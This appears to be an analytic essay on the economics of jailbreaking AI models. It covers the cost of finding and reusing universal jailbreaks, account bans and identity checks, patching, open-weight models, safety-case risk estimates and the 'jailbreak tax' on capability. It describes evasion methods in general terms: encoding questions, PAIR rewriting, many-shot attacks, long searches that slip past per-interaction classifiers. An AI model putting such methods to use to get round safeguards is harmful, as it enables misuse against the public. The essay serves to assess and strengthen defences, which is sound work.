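In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) apply a similar rule to ordinary cybercrime. They multiply the profit per victim by the number of victims, then subtract the one-time cost of finding a weakness and building a tool to exploit it. A program with 10,000 users is probably easier to break into than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so criminals have mostly attacked popular software.

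A universal jailbreak has the same cost structure. If it costs $F$ to find and $c$ each time someone uses it, then over $n$ uses the average cost per use is

$$\frac{F}{n}+c$$

Suppose a jailbreak costs $30,000 to find and 50 cents per use, and each use is worth $5 to the attacker. It takes about 6,700 uses to recover the cost of finding it. One person making 20 requests a day would need about 11 months, but 500 people each working at that rate would need less than a day.

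| Number of uses | Average cost per use |
|---|---|
| 1 | $30,000.50 |
| 100 | $300.50 |
| 10,000 | $3.50 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.53 |

If the finder posts the jailbreak online for free, everyone else pays only the 50 cents. The finder may be a hobbyist who wanted the challenge and meant no harm. A developer who compares the $30,000 with what a single criminal could earn will therefore overestimate the protection.

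### Bans, identity checks and patches

Developers can make the search more expensive by banning accounts that repeatedly trigger their classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute avoided this cost in its automated search because its accounts were exempt from bans. Suppose an ordinary attacker's search triggers the classifiers 100,000 times and the developer bans each account after 50 flags. The attacker then needs 2,000 accounts, which cost $4,000 at $2 each, or $200,000 if identity checks raise the price of a usable account to $100. The institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because a defense that checks each interaction separately can't detect a long search.

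These measures burden legitimate users. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) that in early November 2026 OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card. It also describes a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" and reinstated with an apology 11 days later. Anthropic asks some Claude users for identity documents and selfie scans, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Several Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said they lost their accounts after such checks, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed that nationality was the reason.

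Patches raise the cost per use by limiting how long a jailbreak can be reused. If people use the $30,000 jailbreak 500 times a day and the developer blocks it after one day, each use has cost $60.50. If the developer takes 60 days, each use has cost $1.50. Sharing a jailbreak widely also makes it easier for the developer to notice, so an attacker has to choose between more uses per day and more days before it is blocked.

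One example of an attack can be enough for a provider to patch it. In *Rapid Response* (2024), the best methods cut the success of a jailbreaking strategy more than 15-fold after seeing a single instance of it, but some methods did noticeably worse on variants of the same strategy. Timm and colleagues expected providers to have blocked widely circulated prompts, so they built their toolkit by writing new versions based on the same ideas. After a patch, an attacker may therefore have to pay only for a new variant, which could cost far less than the original $30,000.

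### Other models set a ceiling

An attacker doesn't have to attack the best-protected model. If $C_m$ is the cost of breaking model $m$, the cost that matters is

$$\min_{m\in\mathcal{M}} C_m$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ contains every model good enough for the attacker's purpose. A company can raise the cost of breaking its own model to $100,000 and gain society very little if a similar model costs $60 to break. Timm and colleagues warn that attackers could shop around in this way, having found jailbreaks for under $300 on two leading models and none on two others.

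Open-weight models further limit how much effort a defender can require of an attacker. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out that people can run GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, without a commercial provider. This means nobody can ban those users or patch their copies.

Safeguards on a closed model mainly keep attackers from using abilities that open models don't yet have. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and another open model performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. An attacker who needs only that much ability can use GLM-5.2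 and avoid the safeguards on newer closed models.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

To decide whether safeguards are strong enough, a developer has to know how many people the extra effort they require would stop. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate this for a hypothetical AI assistant. It considers attackers with little or no relevant experience and a budget of less than $30,000, who want to cause large-scale harm and spend at least two weeks trying. The developer has to show that the expected harm the assistant adds stays below a fixed threshold.

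The first half of the method measures effort:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a novice would need to ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get answers, taking the requests in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests answered against time spent.
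3. The developer adds the time that bans would cost. Real bans would interrupt the red-teamers' search, so the test only tells them when they would have lost an account. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.
4. The developer combines and extends the curves to estimate $E(r)$, the total time needed to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests.

The second half converts time into risk. Experts estimate $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$, the chance that a novice succeeds after working for time $t$ with an unprotected model. If the novice makes $Q$ requests a day, $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days without safeguards and $r/Q+E(r)$ days with them. The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later:

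$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Experts also estimate $f(t)$, the distribution of how long people will keep trying before they give up. With $a$ attempts a year and damage $D$ per success, the expected annual damage is

$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

The developer calculates $R$ for a world with the protected model and for a world without it. The difference, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift, is the risk the model adds.

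In the invented example below, the safeguards force attackers to spend two days on evasion for every day of useful work, so they achieve in 90 days what would take 30 with an unprotected model.

| People give up after | Share of people | Success without the model | Success with an unprotected model | Success with a protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 90 days | 30% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
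| 180 days | 10% | 3% | 20% | 6% |
| Average | | 0.66% | 6.2% | 1.5% |

If attackers make two attempts a year, the unprotected model adds about one successful attack every 9 years and the protected model adds about one every 60 years.

The result depends on when people have to spend the extra time. Suppose each person instead spends 20 days finding a universal jailbreak and then has unrestricted use of the model. Someone who gives up after 30 days still gets 10 useful days, but someone who lasts 90 days gets 70 instead of 30, and someone who lasts 180 gets 160 instead of 60. If the chance of success rises linearly between the values in the table, the average chance is about 4.3 percent, and the model adds one successful attack every 14 years. Most expert tests report the time to a first universal jailbreak, but this is of little use for estimating risk unless the tester also knows how much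 effort each later request takes.

### When the developer has to respond

Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that releases its model only if the estimated risk is below a threshold. After release, the red team keeps searching for jailbreaks for months and watches for them on social media and black markets. The developer also buys jailbreaks when their price falls to what a novice might pay. If the forecast shows risk crossing the threshold, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access.

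One month is only an example, and the researchers show how to check whether it is short enough. They simulate many attempts that start at different times, then make all the safeguards fail at once, as if someone had published a universal jailbreak. In their example, risk takes three months to cross the threshold because people still need time to finish their projects. If a jailbreak let a novice cause large-scale harm within days, one month would be much too long.

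A dispute in June 2026 showed how hard it can be to agree on what a jailbreak requires. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how researchers at Amazon and other companies reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Anthropic called the jailbreak potentially narrow and didn't immediately disable the model. The US Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic cut off all public access. At least some outsiders had access again by mid-July, when Timm and colleagues tested the model.

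CNAS proposes judging a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it works in long agentic tasks as well as single exchanges, how dangerous the abilities it unlocks are, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The last criterion roughly measures reuse. The effort needed to find a jailbreak would not, by itself, distinguish a method that only one expert team can use from a prompt that anyone can copy.

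### The assumptions that matter most

Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose them conservatively. The most important assumption is that red-teamers are at least as good at evading safeguards as the novices they represent. They recommend hiring people with proven skill, paying them for success and giving them no shares in the company. A novice can still outperform the red team by getting a better jailbreak from someone else.

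Sharing also undermines the assumptions that attempts are independent and that their number stays fixed, because a published jailbreak helps every attacker at once and might persuade more people to try. The simulation leaves out the possible increase in attempts, so the three-month figure could be too optimistic. The simulation also doesn't apply to a jailbreak that a small group keeps secret, since the developer wouldn't know that the month had begun.

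Estimates of how long people would persist, and how likely they are to succeed, come mostly from expert judgment, because large-scale attacks of this kind are too rare to provide much data. In the invented example, doubling the share of people who last 180 days, and reducing the share who give up after 30 by the same amount, would raise the protected model's average from 1.5 to about 2.1 percent. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and it is more useful for finding out which estimates matter than for producing a figure to trust on its own.

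Measured uplift also depends on the choice of baseline. If a free open model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.66 to 1.4 percent, the uplift from the protected model nearly disappears, even though the world has become more dangerous. A developer could then pass the test partly because other developers have weaker safeguards.

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a more general procedure that doesn't require a numerical risk model. Developers first state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind. They then list safeguards of three kinds: those that stop users from getting harmful behavior, those that keep attackers off the system, and those that maintain the other two over time. Next, they collect evidence, including from outside testers, and plan regular reassessment. Finally, they decide whether all of this is sufficient, ideally with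 outside review. The procedure would make gaps easier to see, but it leaves developers to decide how much effort an attack should require.

### Does a jailbroken model keep its abilities?

A jailbreak is worth less if it makes the model's answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define the loss as

$$\text{jailbreak tax}=\frac{\text{normal accuracy}-\text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

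counting only questions that the jailbroken model answers. To measure it safely, they made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions with known answers, then used eight jailbreaks to get around the refusals. Some attacks, such as many-shot jailbreaking, cost the model almost nothing, while PAIR, the rewriting attack, cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92 percent. Attacks that succeeded more often didn't consistently have a lower tax. Neither did larger models, in a comparison of Llama 3.1 versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

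A year later, Anthropic researchers found that more capable models lose less performance when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. The average jailbreak tax was 33.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 7.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning.

Differences between the attacks may explain part of the disagreement. PAIR rewrites the question and can distort it, while Zhu and colleagues' jailbreaks put the original question into a fixed template. Of their 28 jailbreaks, 19 hide the question in a code. More capable models are better at decoding, so the encoding degrades their answers less. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best, as a determined attacker would.

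Jailbreaking still makes the model less capable for attackers who lack the best methods. Most of the 28 jailbreaks didn't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, and some elaborate codes that often got past them reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. But the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack got past them at least 92 percent of the time and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2 percent. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on this loss of ability in a safety case.

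Small losses may matter more in long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each right 95 percent of the time, it completes the task 36 percent of the time. A tax of 7.7 percent on each step would reduce that to 7 percent, unless the attacker can spot and correct the errors. In a preliminary test of an agentic task, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40 percent, even with a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be only helpful. This is a reason to measure the tax on whole tasks that attackers want done, not only on exam questions.

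### What delay is worth

Safeguards can reduce harm even if attackers eventually get past all of them, because defenders can use the delay to fix weaknesses. Suppose attackers with a new AI ability would cause $100 million of damage, and defenders fix half of the remaining weaknesses every six months. Keeping the ability from attackers for six months cuts the damage to $50 million, and a year cuts it to $25 million. If defenders fix nothing, the delay only postpones the damage.

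This is why the time gap between closed and open models matters for security. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that a shorter gap gives cyber defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions one way to use that time, a US government competition to build AI systems that protect critical infrastructure. Delay also gives some attackers time to lose interest, make mistakes or attract attention, which is how safeguards reduce risk in Clymer and colleagues' model.

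The main objection to relying on attacker effort is that a single success could be enough for a catastrophe. If 1,000 people each have a one-in-1,000 chance of causing one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. Making each person ten times less likely to succeed lowers that chance to about 10 percent, which is a great improvement but still not safe. The people who keep trying are also likely to be the most skilled and determined, so requiring even more effort may deter few of them.

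Clymer and colleagues accept that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, and they leave open how to handle fast-moving threats. For such threats, a developer could offer the dangerous abilities only to verified specialists, or try to keep the model from learning the relevant knowledge by removing it from the training data. Clymer and colleagues doubt that removal will always work, because much of that knowledge has legitimate uses.
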